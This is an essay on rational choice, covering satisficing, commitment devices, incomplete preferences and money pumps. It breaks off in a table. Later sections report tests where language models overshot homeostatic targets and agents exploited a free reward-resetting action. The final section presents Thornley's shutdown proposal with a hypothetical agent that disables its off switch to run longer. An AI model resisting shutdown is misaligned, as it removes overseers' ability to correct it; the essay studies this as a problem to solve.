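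Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, describes someone walking along a cafeteria counter who wants a balanced and reasonably tasty meal. If she is satisficing, she takes the first meal that meets this standard. If the salad (B) comes before the soup with bread and coffee (A++), she may take the salad without seeing the soup, so we can't infer from her choice which she prefers.

She could instead try to work out when to stop looking. If she had a 10% chance of finding a meal worth 20 units more to her, looking further would be worth 2 units on average, and she should stop if the trouble of looking outweighed that. Schmidtz distinguishes this calculation from satisficing. A satisficer stops because the salad is good enough, often without knowing the chance of finding something better.

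Tyson states satisficing as a formal rule. An option x is acceptable on a menu M if

f(x) ≥ θ(M),

where f(x) is the option's value to the chooser and θ(M) is her threshold for that menu. The threshold can't be higher than the value of the best option, but it can change from menu to menu. In Tyson's example, four options are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all four are available the threshold is 1, so the option worth 1 is acceptable. When the worthless option is removed the threshold rises to 3, and only the best option will do. This violates contraction consistency. Tyson's explanation is that people may fail to notice some of their own preferences on a larger menu but notice them on a smaller one.

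Even this rule wouldn't lead the canteen customer to settle on the salad over A++. If she values A++ more than the soup alone, and the soup more than the salad, then A++ meets any threshold that the salad meets. She might take the salad on some days, but the rule gives her no reason to prefer it.

### The snack beside the desk

Simon thought that a firm with several satisfactory alternatives would choose the best one it knew about. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, argues that a person can reasonably reject a better option even when she knows it is available. He develops the idea further in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989).

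In Slote's example, it is mid-afternoon and you have had a good lunch. You are neither hungry nor full, and you would enjoy a chocolate bar. There are free ones in a refrigerator next to your desk, but you don't take one because you are fine as you are. Slote stipulates that you aren't dieting, saving your appetite for dinner or too busy to eat. Satiation can't explain the refusal, since you would enjoy the snack, and neither can the effort of finding one, since the refrigerator is next to you.

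Slote thinks the refusal shows moderation. An ascetic deliberately leaves herself unsatisfied, whereas a moderate person wants to be satisfied and doesn't care about having more than that. The Epicureans also praised moderation, but as a way to have more pleasure or less pain over a lifetime, which Slote's office worker doesn't expect from refusing the snack.

A chocolate bar may seem too trivial to count as a good that she has given up. Slote therefore turns to fairy tales, in which someone granted a single wish asks for enough money to live comfortably for the rest of her life. She admits that more would make her better off, but keeps to her wish when asked if she is sure. Slote grants that some people would have other reasons for wishing modestly, such as a fear of offending whoever grants the wish or of being corrupted by wealth, but he sees no reason to assume that everyone must.

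Slote also describes a man selling his house who has a firm offer that he considers good enough. The buyer doesn't expect an answer for several days, so the seller could wait for a higher bid without losing the offer, but he accepts immediately. Slote says that if the seller had firm offers of both $80,000 and $90,000, he could take the $90,000. Accepting a higher offer that has already been made isn't "grubbing", though holding out for more money might be. The seller also can't be sure that he will never need the extra $10,000, whereas the fairy-tale wish covers everything the person will need. Slote's case for moderation therefore gives little support to someone who turns down the higher of two firm offers.

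### Whether "good enough" is a reason

Philip Pettit objected that someone who picks moderate wealth has a reason to choose it, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Schmidtz makes the same point with a seller who has offers of $200,000 and $210,000, finds both satisfactory, and prefers the larger. Being satisfactory can't be a reason to prefer the smaller offer, because the larger one is satisfactory too.

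One of Slote's replies is that people don't always need a reason to choose one option over another. He recalls reading that the British politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes trying to decide whether to take the left or the right staircase to a party. That example doesn't help the seller, because neither staircase was better, whereas the extra $10,000 gives the seller a reason to take the larger offer. Schmidtz grants that a woman who is late for her train can sensibly grab any blouse from her closet, because comparing them would waste time, but the seller has already compared his two offers.

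Slote's other reply is stronger. A moderate person can have a reason to reject great wealth, namely that it is much more than she needs. This reason applies only to the larger fortune, so it avoids Schmidtz's objection. But if she counts the surplus against the larger fortune, she seems to rank the smaller one higher all things considered, and so to be choosing what she thinks is best.

Slote answers that what a person most wants can differ from what is best for her. Someone who prefers to give her life for others isn't thereby pursuing her own greatest good. Similarly, a person can admit that great wealth would make her better off and still not want it. This seems right, and it clears her of inconsistency, because she doesn't prefer A++ to A all things considered, even though A++ would be better for her. But Pettit's objection still works against someone who does prefer the chocolate bar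 all things considered and turns it down only because her afternoon is good enough without it.

Schmidtz accepts that someone may value moderation for itself, and may therefore choose the more moderate of two satisfactory options. That person could have good reasons to cultivate this preference, such as finding extravagance distracting. This is a good defence if she really has the preference, but her saying so after one puzzling refusal is weak evidence that she does. If she does, we should expect her to turn down other things she doesn't need, and to take the snack on a day when she has missed lunch.

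His main explanation of satisficing relies on the distinction between local and global aims. A local aim concerns one part of a person's life, such as her house or career, while her global aim is for her life as a whole to go well. Looking for the best toothpaste would leave less time for things that matter more, so she can serve her global aim by buying the first satisfactory tube. This also explains why an office worker might make a habit of ignoring the refrigerator, since she then doesn't have to decide about chocolate every afternoon. The explanation works less well if a colleague holds out a chocolate bar and she has already thought about whether she wants it, because declining then saves her little effort.

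Schmidtz also doubts our intuitions about the man selling his house. In real life, turning down a satisfactory offer is risky. Slote asks us to imagine that there is no risk, but our sympathy for the seller may still come from knowing how house sales usually go.

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka defends refusing Slote's snack by asking whether anyone would be required to provide it. A bystander should try to make you happier if you are miserable, but she needn't fetch you chocolate if you are already content. Hurka concludes that nobody has to raise anyone's pleasure or contentment, including her own, above a reasonable level. If he is right, you don't need a special reason to refuse the chocolate, because you were never required to take it. This answers Pettit's objection more directly than appealing to a taste for moderation does. But Hurka's conclusion is easier to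 accept for the pleasure of a snack than for $10,000, which the seller could spend on things that matter more than being content.

Hurka doesn't think it is enough for a person's pleasure to come close to the best available. By that standard, someone in pain could refuse the best treatment if it was only slightly better than the alternative, while a contented person would have to seek more pleasure whenever something wonderful became available.

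Other defenders of satisficing argue that always choosing the best would demand too much of people. *We Are Optimizers* replies that optimizing needn't be so demanding, because an optimizer can use satisficing as a tool. This seems a good answer to the worry about endless calculation, but it doesn't affect Hurka's argument, which would apply even if the office worker could compare her options without effort.

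### Satiable goals in AI systems

An AI system can also have a goal that it can satisfy completely. One example is homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. A system with this goal should turn down any more of that quantity once it has enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether the language models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini would do so.

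Each run lasted 100 steps. At every step, the model chose how much of a resource to consume. Consumption raised a level that also moved up and down at random. If the level rose above its target, the model had to consume nothing and wait for it to fall. Both models mostly succeeded with one level to control, but with two independent levels they sometimes pushed one far above its target.

In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels fairly close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. It then continued consuming the second resource after that level was too high, and the level finished 227 above its target. In another run, it increased its consumption from 15 units at a time to 20, then 25, and eventually 325, and that level finished 10,978 above its target.

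The models had handled the task well at first, so they probably didn't misunderstand the instructions. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected these runs to illustrate the failures and don't report overall failure rates, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best, which may not have the same problem.

Another test used two resources that had diminishing returns but were always worth having more of. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its harvest between them, then took only the first resource for the last 90 steps. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If each total were worth its square root, these would be worth about 45 together, compared with about 50 for an even split. The model used its harvest poorly, but this isn't an example of ignoring satiation, because more of the first resource was still worth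 something. Telling the models that they needed to balance the two resources improved their performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may start to copy their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, or they may fall back on an assumption that more is always better. Another version of *BioBlue* favours the first explanation, but leaves open why the problem appears only when there are several goals.

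The test with a renewable food supply gives some support to the idea that the models copy their earlier actions. GPT-4o mini let the supply grow to its maximum but then harvested too little, and in one run it was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units at the end. If it had a general tendency to take more, it would have harvested too much. Claude 3.5 Haiku did harvest too much, though, so the two models may have failed for different reasons. Hiding the models' earlier actions, which they don't need for the task, could test this. If they then stopped overshooting, copying would be the likely cause.

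Language models can also overuse a shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an earlier study, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. An agent may benefit from taking more of a shared resource even when this harms the group, so overuse is not evidence that the agent failed to recognise when it had enough.

An evaluator shouldn't assume that a coherent agent always takes more. In the homeostasis test, an evaluator who assumed this would pass the model that consumed 325 units and fail a model that stopped at the target.

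A satiable goal can also go wrong during training. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied small agents, not language models, that learned by trial and error from rewards. Each agent had three needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need had a level h between 0 and 1 that could grow over time, and the agent's total drive D was the sum of the three squared levels. Its reward at each step was the fall in its drive:

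r = D(before) − D(after)

If the needs grow, the agent loses as much reward as it would gain by bringing them back down. Its total reward from satisfying them is therefore its starting drive minus its final drive. Each need started at 0.5, so the agent began with a drive of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and could earn at most 0.75 this way. It could earn up to 1 more by completing its task, which in one environment was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

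Metoyer then gave the agents an action that instantly reset all three needs to zero. The agents learned the key-and-door task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it, even though finishing the task still earned more than giving up. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more than 0.75 by reaching the goal, and the best strategy was to reset the needs once or twice and still finish the task. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned the task in every run.

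In the runs with a free reset, the agents' choices of action stayed close to random, which suggests that they had failed to learn the task rather than learned to prefer easy satisfaction to reaching the goal.

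## Choosing a contract that can only pay less: restraint as commitment

Slote's office worker leaves the free chocolate alone because she values moderation, and she finds this restraint easy. Someone who finds it hard might prefer an empty refrigerator. Similarly, a worker who expects to slack off later might choose a contract that can pay her less than the alternative but never more.

### A target with a penalty and no bonus

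In a 13-month field experiment at a data-entry firm in Mysore, India, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (*Self-Control at Work*, 2015) let workers choose a contract that could lower their pay but never raise it. The workers typed information from scanned images and earned 0.03 rupees for each accurate field, plus a small fee for turning up. On some days they could set themselves a target. A worker who reached it earned the usual rate, but one who fell short earned half that rate for everything she typed that day.

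| Fields typed | Pay with no target (rupees) | Pay with a target of 5,000 (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 120 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 150 |
| 6,000 | 180 | 180 |

Let A be the contract with the target and A++ the ordinary contract. A++ pays at least as much as A however much the typist types, and more if she falls short of the target. In money terms, anyone who sets a target is choosing a dominated option.

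The main part of the experiment covered 102 workers over eight months. Each day, a random draw gave each worker the ordinary contract, a target the researchers had set, or the chance to choose her own target. Some workers chose in the morning and others the evening before. They could choose a target of zero, which was the same as the ordinary contract. When workers had the choice and came to work, they set a target above zero 36% of the time, though 16% of workers never did and a quarter did at least 60% of the time.

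Having the choice raised output by 2% on average, which implies an increase of about 6% when workers set a target. Kaur and colleagues estimate that it would take an 18% higher piece rate to produce the same increase. Earnings rose by about 3% when workers chose the evening before. The rise was smaller when they chose in the morning, and could have been due to chance. Workers missed only 2.6% of the targets they set themselves, so they seldom paid the penalty. They missed 9% to 14% of the targets researchers set, and those targets did not clearly raise their earnings.

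### Why a worker might want the penalty

Suppose a worker has typed 4,000 fields by mid-afternoon and could type another 1,000. Typing them would earn her 30 rupees on payday, and the effort would be as bad for her as losing 25 rupees. In the morning, when the effort and the pay are both in the future, she thinks the extra work is worth doing. By the afternoon, the effort is immediate but payday is still days away, so she values the pay at only 70% of its amount. The 30 rupees are now worth 21 to her, which is less than the 25 she would need to justify the effort, so she stops.

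With a target of 5,000, stopping would leave her with 60 rupees instead of 150. In the afternoon she values the 90 rupees she would lose at 63, which is more than 25, so she keeps going. By her morning judgement, the target makes her 5 rupees better off. If she had judged the work the same way all day, the target could not have helped her.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed this conflict between plans and later choices in 1955. In the classic remedy, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Thomas Schelling, another economist, pointed out that people do similar things every day, such as putting the alarm clock across the room so they have to get out of bed to turn it off.

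The drawback of such a commitment is that circumstances can change. If the office network fails and the worker can't get past 4,000 fields, the target costs her 60 rupees. She gains only 5 rupees from it on a normal day, so she should set the target only if the chance of a failure is below 1 in 13.

This risk may explain a result that Kaur and colleagues did not expect. They had predicted that workers would set higher targets the evening before, when they were further from the temptation to slack off, but evening targets were on average no higher than morning ones. Workers choosing in the evening did not yet know how fast the network would be. Those at computers that worked well on a slow network were 6.6 percentage points more likely to set a target in the evening than in the morning, while those at other computers were slightly less likely to. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers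 found it only after seeing the results.

Paydays provide more direct evidence of a self-control problem. The firm paid everyone weekly, and the researchers randomly assigned each worker a payday of Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday. Output was 8% higher at the end of a worker's pay week than at the beginning. Kaur and colleagues calculate that impatience at a constant rate could explain this only if workers discounted money by 4% a day, which would make a rupee due in a year worth less than a millionth of a rupee today. More likely, workers gave extra weight to immediate effort, and this mattered less as payday approached.

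### When resisting is unpleasant

The worker in the example needs the target because she would otherwise give in. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in 2001 in which temptation can make a person worse off even if she resists it. The value of a menu M is

U(M) = max[u + v] − max v

Here u measures how good an option is in the person's considered judgement, and v measures how tempting it is. Each maximum is taken over the options on the menu. She chooses the option with the highest u + v, and the menu's value to her is that sum minus the v of the most tempting option.

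Suppose a salad has u = 4 and v = 0, and a cake has u = 0 and v = 3.

| Menu | She eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Cake | Cake | 3 − 3 = 0 |

She eats the salad whether or not there is cake, but resisting the cake lowers her utility by 3, so she should prefer a restaurant that serves only salad. If the cake's temptation value were 5, she would eat it whenever it was available, and the menu with both would be worth 0, the same as cake alone.

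In the standard theory, a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it, so adding cake could never make it worse. But the diner still ranks the three menus in a clear order, so her preference for the smaller menu doesn't create a cycle. Her choices at the table are also consistent. The sum u + v is 4 for the salad and 3 for the cake on every menu, so she chooses the salad whenever it is available and never violates contraction consistency. An observer would see no sign of temptation in what she eats, and would have to watch her choose a restaurant to detect it. Sen's fasting man has the opposite preference, because he wants plenty of food to be available so that he can refuse it.

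Experimenters can test whether resisting a temptation is a burden by letting people remove it. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) describes a laboratory experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which people doing a tedious task could give up access to a tempting story. About 38% gave it up when doing so was free, and 26% did when it cost them something. The second version is the better test because people who didn't care about the story could also give it up when doing so was free.

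### Committing to exercise less

People may also accept a commitment by mistake. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym in the Midwestern United States a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made at least 12 visits in the next four weeks. Like the data-entry contract, the conditional offer could never pay more, yet 49% of members chose it.

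The researchers also offered members $80 if they made 11 or fewer visits. Someone who thought she exercised too much might want this contract, but 31% of members chose it, which would be a large share to have that problem. Of those who accepted the contract for more visits, 43% also accepted the one for fewer, though nobody can sensibly want both as a means of self-control.

When few people want a contract, errors can push its acceptance rate well above the share who want it. Suppose 5% of people want the contract, and everybody makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Then 4.5% of all people accept it because they want it and 9.5% accept it by mistake, for a total of 14%. Both groups err at the same rate, but the group that can accept by mistake is much larger.

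If some people make more errors than others, the same people will tend to accept both contracts. Suppose half the members want neither contract and choose carefully, while the other half toss a coin for each contract. A quarter of all members would accept each contract, but half of those who accept one would also accept the other. Carrera and colleagues found a similar pattern with targets of 8, 12 and 16 visits. Another possible cause is that some people like to say yes to whatever an experimenter offers.

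Members who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet the target for more visits and less likely to meet the target for fewer, so they had not simply misread one contract as the other. People also accepted the contract for fewer visits even when they did not already plan to stay below its limit. Those who expected to exceed it by two or four visits were nearly as likely to accept the contract as everyone else.

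Carrera and colleagues also told some members how often they had been going to the gym, and that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered acceptance of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points. If members had accepted these contracts because they understood their self-control problem, we might expect a reminder of it to raise demand. But a member who realises how often she fails to go may also realise that she is likely to lose the $80. Of those who accepted the 12-visit contract, 35% missed the target. The researchers estimate that accepting it left members $18.69 worse off on average, even after counting the health benefits of the extra exercise.

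### A penalty that is too small

A person who knows she needs a commitment can still choose one that doesn't work. John studied a savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a goal, such as paying school fees, and agreed to make regular deposits towards it. They also chose a penalty, which the bank would give to charity if they fell three deposits behind. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one.

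Of the 423 people who received the offer, 27% accepted. On average, the offer increased savings at the bank by 429 pesos per person, or about three days' wages, compared with a control group. But 55% of the clients who opened an account defaulted, usually losing 150 to 300 pesos.

John's explanation is that many clients knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it. In a simplified version of her model, with no risk of losing income, a penalty works only if it is at least

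cost of saving now − β × later benefit

where β is the weight a person gives to the future when a deposit is due. Suppose saving for a goal means giving up 2,000 pesos of spending, and reaching it will be worth 2,600. A client whose β is 0.6 needs a penalty of at least 440 pesos. If she believes her β is 0.7, she will think 180 is enough. When the time comes to save, the goal and the avoided penalty are together worth 1,740 to her, which is less than 2,000. She gives up and loses 180 pesos, so she would have been better off with no commitment.

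A client who knows her β is 0.6 may decline the account because she would lose 440 pesos if illness or a lost job kept her from saving. This fits John's finding that present-biased people, who are more impatient about a delay that starts now than about the same delay in the future, were less likely to accept the account if they reported more temptation. Those who did accept chose larger penalties.

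Bad luck probably explains some of the defaults, but too many came right at the start for it to explain them all. Of the 63 clients who defaulted, 35 made no deposit after the first. Those 35 were nearly a third of all clients, whereas emergencies such as illness or job loss occurred at a rate of only about 3% a week. And 80% of clients had chosen the smallest penalty allowed. Some may instead have overestimated their future income or given in to a persuasive marketer, but those would also be mistakes.

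| Commitment | Accepted | Missed by those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Daily typing target (Kaur and colleagues) | 36% of occasions | 2.6% of occasions |
| 12 gym visits in four weeks (Carrera and colleagues) | 49% of members | 35% |
| Regular savings deposits (John) | 27% of people | 55% |

The typists could change their target every time they had the choice, while the gym members and savers committed themselves for weeks or months. A low failure rate does not prove that people needed the commitment, though, because some might have reached their target without it.

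### Choices that last

A change in behaviour is also weak evidence that people wanted the commitment that caused it. In one part of the gym study, some members received the $80 incentive for 12 visits whether or not they had preferred it to $80 for certain. The incentive raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted the contract and by 4.0 among those who had not.

The typists' choices over time are more informative. Kaur and colleagues measured how much each worker's output rose on paydays under the ordinary contract, and used this as a sign of her self-control problem. At first, workers with large and small payday effects set targets about equally often, so many of them may just have been trying the contract out. After two months, those with large payday effects were about 21 percentage points more likely to set a target, mostly because the others set targets less and less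 often. Workers with small payday effects became 12 percentage points less likely to set a target after missing one, but missing a target had no such effect on those with large payday effects.

Random error doesn't explain why the two groups diverged, or why the workers with large payday effects kept setting targets. The option to set a target also raised output and earnings among these workers, but not detectably among the others. It helped less on paydays, when the temptation to slack off should be weakest.

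Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because workers scored 93% on average in a test of how the contracts worked, and the better educated set targets more often. Workers had little reason to use targets to impress their employer, who could see how much they typed. Some may have enjoyed having a target for its own sake. Kaur and colleagues can't rule this out, but such enjoyment doesn't explain the connection with paydays.

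A standard test of impatience, in which the typists chose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later, did little to predict who set targets. The study also offered no contract for typing less, so anyone who accepted a contract by mistake appeared to want to work harder. The 36% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many choices reflected a real need for restraint, although the pattern over time shows that some did.

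There was real demand for commitment in the gym study too, but the contracts were a poor way to detect it. Carrera and colleagues also asked members how much they would pay for a reward for each visit. Someone who expects eight visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more, the difference suggests that she values the push to go more often. When the reward was $1 a visit, members expected to make 12.9 visits but valued the reward at $18.30 on average. Random errors in these valuations tend to cancel out in the average because they can be too low or too high, but errors don't cancel out this way when people can only accept or refuse a contract.

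The larger rewards gave a smaller estimate, but members were still willing to pay about $1.78 for each extra visit a reward would lead them to make. Telling them how much people overestimate their attendance increased the value they placed on changing their behaviour, although it made them less willing to accept the contracts. They seem to have wanted help going to the gym without risking $80.

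## Refusing a small improvement when two options cannot be ranked

The typists who set targets knew they wanted to get more typing done, so they turned down a contract that could only pay them more. People can also turn down extra money because they can't say which of two things they want more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer (A) or as a clarinettist (B). Neither career seems better to her. Suppose the law firm offers her another $100 a year (A+). She prefers A+ to A, but neither A+ nor B seems better to her, and she may well choose B.

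### The small-improvement argument

Someone who ranks two things exactly level will let anything break the tie. If she can have either of two ten-dollar notes, and one comes with a penny, she takes that one. The lawyer's raise should work in the same way if she was indifferent between the careers:

- she prefers A+ to A;
- she is indifferent between A and B;
- so she should prefer A+ to B.

She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she wasn't indifferent between A and B. She didn't prefer either one, so the pair was unranked.

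Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give an example in which you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, so if you save your father, you will get counselling for your mother's death. You would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't settle the choice. This example may persuade people partly because it seems callous to let the counselling count. Their other example avoids this problem. You can't decide between a picnic and bowling, and you learn that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. You would take the cheaper of two identical picnics, so you do care about ten cents, but the increase needn't make you choose bowling.

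### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about why a small improvement to one career doesn't make it better than the other. On the simplest view, the careers are incomparable, which means that neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other comparison holds between them.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good, because they can stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". The clarinettist clearly has a better career than a lawyer who is badly paid and hates her work, so those two careers are comparable. If we improve the legal career in small steps, each in a single respect, we eventually reach the successful lawyer's career. Chang thinks that no step this small could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the clarinettist and the successful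 lawyer must also be comparable, although none of the three usual relations holds between them. *Parity and Comparability* objects that the premise about small steps may assume what Chang needs to prove, because someone who believes in incomparability already thinks that it begins at one of those steps.

John Broome thinks that these cases involve vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that A+ is better than B. He argues that as the lawyer's salary rises, law eventually becomes clearly the better career, but there seems to be no exact salary at which this happens. Just below the salaries at which law is clearly better, it is false that music is better and not quite false that law is. Broome holds that this difference is enough to make law better, so definite incomparability can't change gradually into law being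 better. If the boundary is blurred, he concludes, the whole range is vague. Critics have offered counterexamples to his premise, and Chang argues that vagueness doesn't explain her cases. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the more modest claim that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. That seems right, since the argument's only evidence is the person's reluctance to say that A+ is better than B.

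The dispute makes little difference to whether someone can coherently choose the clarinet over A+. Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability alike, because on either view she has no preference for A+ over the clarinet to violate. If "better" is vague, her choice isn't clearly a mistake. It may also be that one career is better for her and she doesn't know which. She might then choose the worse one, but she wouldn't be contradicting any of her preferences.

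### Telling an unranked pair from a preference

Incomplete preferences permit someone to choose B over A+, a slightly improved version of A, only if A and B were unranked. A canteen customer who prefers the soup to the salad therefore can't defend choosing the salad over soup with bread and coffee by saying that some lunches are hard to compare.

An observer can't tell from a single choice which customer made it, because someone who can't rank two options still has to take one. Suppose a person tosses a coin whenever she can't rank a pair. She takes A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, and she always takes A+ over A. A quarter of the time, her three choices will look like a preference cycle, even though none of them goes against her preferences.

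An observer can test whether a choice reflects a preference by repeating it, since someone tossing coins would pick A over B ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. She should also vary the order of the options, because people may settle hard choices by habit, such as taking whatever comes first. Letting people answer "no preference" would not distinguish an unranked pair from an equal one. For that she needs to improve one option slightly, because an indifferent person will then choose it every time, while someone who cannot rank the two may still refuse it.

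A large enough improvement should also settle the choice. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks. She can't decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, and the offer of a fifth matchstick doesn't help her decide. But she would gladly give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. Someone who refuses a hundred marbles as readily as one must have some other reason for refusing, or have no way of comparing marbles with matchsticks at all.

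### Twenty dollars in a sealed box

In these examples the chooser can see what she is getting. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raises a puzzle about what she should do when she can't. In Doody's version, from *Hard Choices Made Harder*, two sealed boxes each contain a holiday voucher, one for skiing and one for the beach. A coin toss determined which voucher went in which box. The chooser can't rank the holidays, and adding $20 to either would not change that. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box.

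| Box | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | skiing + $20 | beach + $20 |
| Regular | beach | skiing |

There is a simple argument that she must take the larger box. Before anyone added the money, each box gave her a 50% chance of each holiday, so she should have been indifferent between the boxes even though she isn't indifferent between the holidays. The $20 makes the larger box better than it was, so she should now prefer it.

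But suppose she asks what she would prefer if she could look inside the boxes. If the coin landed heads, she would be choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach. If it landed tails, she would be choosing between the beach with $20 and skiing. She would have no preference in either case. She already knows this, so it is hard to see why she must prefer the box with the $20 now.

Bales and colleagues argue that she may take either box. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an act if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. It permits taking the regular box because, whichever way the coin landed, she doesn't prefer what is in the other one. They consider the principle modest and related to the familiar rule against choosing dominated acts.

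Doody points out that each side assumes something the other should reject. If only the possible results and their probabilities matter, the two boxes were equally good before the sweetening. If it also matters how the boxes' results compare on heads and on tails, the boxes were unranked from the start, and adding a small sweetener to one need not make it better than the other.

Hare leans towards taking the money. The extra $20 gives the chooser a reason to prefer the larger box, and anything she can say for the regular box applies equally to the larger one. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, agree, and they reject the argument that appeals to what you would prefer after looking inside the boxes. Suppose one ticket pays a bonus if a coin lands heads and another pays the same bonus if it lands tails. You know you won't be indifferent between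 the tickets once you see the coin, but you should still be indifferent now. So knowing what attitude you would have with full information doesn't always justify adopting it in advance.

They also look at what the chooser cares about in each gamble. In their version, the prizes are careers as a lawyer and a poet, and the sweetener is $1 of salary. Both gambles give the same chance of the more fulfilling career, so neither is better in terms of fulfilment. The sweetened gamble offers $1 more in salary, and the chooser has no remaining reason to prefer the other.

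This seems the stronger side of the argument. If she faced the sealed boxes a hundred times and always took the one with the extra $20, she would end up with about the same mix of holidays as if she always took the other, and $2,000 more. This suggests that a refusal she could defend when she can see the vouchers is much harder to defend when she can't, though it doesn't prove what she should do if she chooses only once.

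Averaging gives a less certain answer when the prizes don't match so neatly. Lederman offers Mira a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which she would gladly accept as a gift, but she doesn't prefer either result of the toss to what she already has. Lederman thinks it would be bizarre for her to want a coin toss between two swaps when she wants neither swap. Under a principle he suggests, Negative Dominance, she can prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

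Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. A job paying $160,000 with 35 days' holiday looks better on both counts than a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone might sensibly prefer the job to the coin toss without preferring it to either of the two packages. Lederman himself shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with a standard axiom about gambles, given Mira's way of valuing marbles and matchsticks. He leaves open whether to give up the principle, revise the axiom, or conclude that rational preferences must be complete.

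### A money pump for the undecided

The usual argument for that last conclusion is another money pump. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, sets out a version by Martin Peterson, which we can apply to the two careers. The chooser holds the better-paid legal job (A+). Someone offers her the orchestra job (B) in exchange, and since she can't rank the two, she may accept. Later she may swap B for the ordinary legal job (A), which she can't rank against B either. Finally, she pays a small fee to trade A for A+, because she prefers A+ to A, and ends up with the job she started with, minus the fee.

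A customer with cyclic preferences prefers to make each trade that leads to her ruin, whereas this chooser is only permitted to make the first two trades and could have refused either. Francis and Gustafsson accordingly note that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles. Still, even before she pays anything, she has gone from A+ to A without making a mistake at any single step.

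She can protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She may still swap A+ for B, but if someone then offers her A for B, she keeps B because she has already given up A+, which is better than A. Bales and colleagues mention defences of this kind, in which people take account of their past choices or commit to a plan. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems supporting this kind of defence, in reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that agents with unranked options end up following dominated strategies.

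Gustafsson's objection to resolute planning applies to this rule too, because whether she may swap B for A depends on whether she once held A+. But the objection is weaker here than for the canteen customer with cyclic preferences, who could keep to a plan only by choosing against her own preference. Someone who can't rank A and B doesn't go against a preference by declining to swap one for the other, so she can base that choice on what she held before.

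Kaivanto proposes a different escape. If all the chooser knows is that A+ beats A, there are three possible rankings, from best to worst:

- A+, B, A
- B, A+, A
- A+, A, B

If each ranking counts as one vote, A+ beats B by two to one, so she would never make the first trade. This stops the pump by requiring her to take the small improvement. It also puts B above A by two to one, merely because A has an improved version. If the orchestra had raised its pay instead, the same method would put A above B. Someone torn between two careers has little reason to accept a ranking that changes in this way.

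### AI agents that don't prefer to keep running

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to give AI agents incomplete preferences on purpose to address the shutdown problem, which is how to ensure that a capable agent with the wrong goals doesn't stop people from switching it off. Making the agent indifferent between a short life and a long one would not be a robust solution, because if it could achieve slightly more by running for longer, it would prefer to do so and might resist shutdown.

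In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. An agent whose goal is to earn money for its user would prefer earning $100 to earning $50 if both runs end on Friday. It would have no preference between a run that ends on Monday and one that ends on Friday, however much it earned in each. On Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

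He compares this with his own taste in ice cream. He can't choose between pistachio and mint, and adding chocolate chips to the mint doesn't help him choose, though he prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If someone added raisins to the mint, he would take the pistachio. But no change, however large, would give his agents a preference between lives of different lengths.

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random need not resist shutdown half the time, because real decisions change the probabilities of different lifespans and resisting uses resources. Suppose an agent is equally likely to run until Monday, earning at most $10, or until Friday, earning at most $100. It could spend $1 to disable its off switch, raising the chance of reaching Friday to 90%.

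| Agent's choice | Earnings if it stops on Monday | Earnings if it stops on Friday | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
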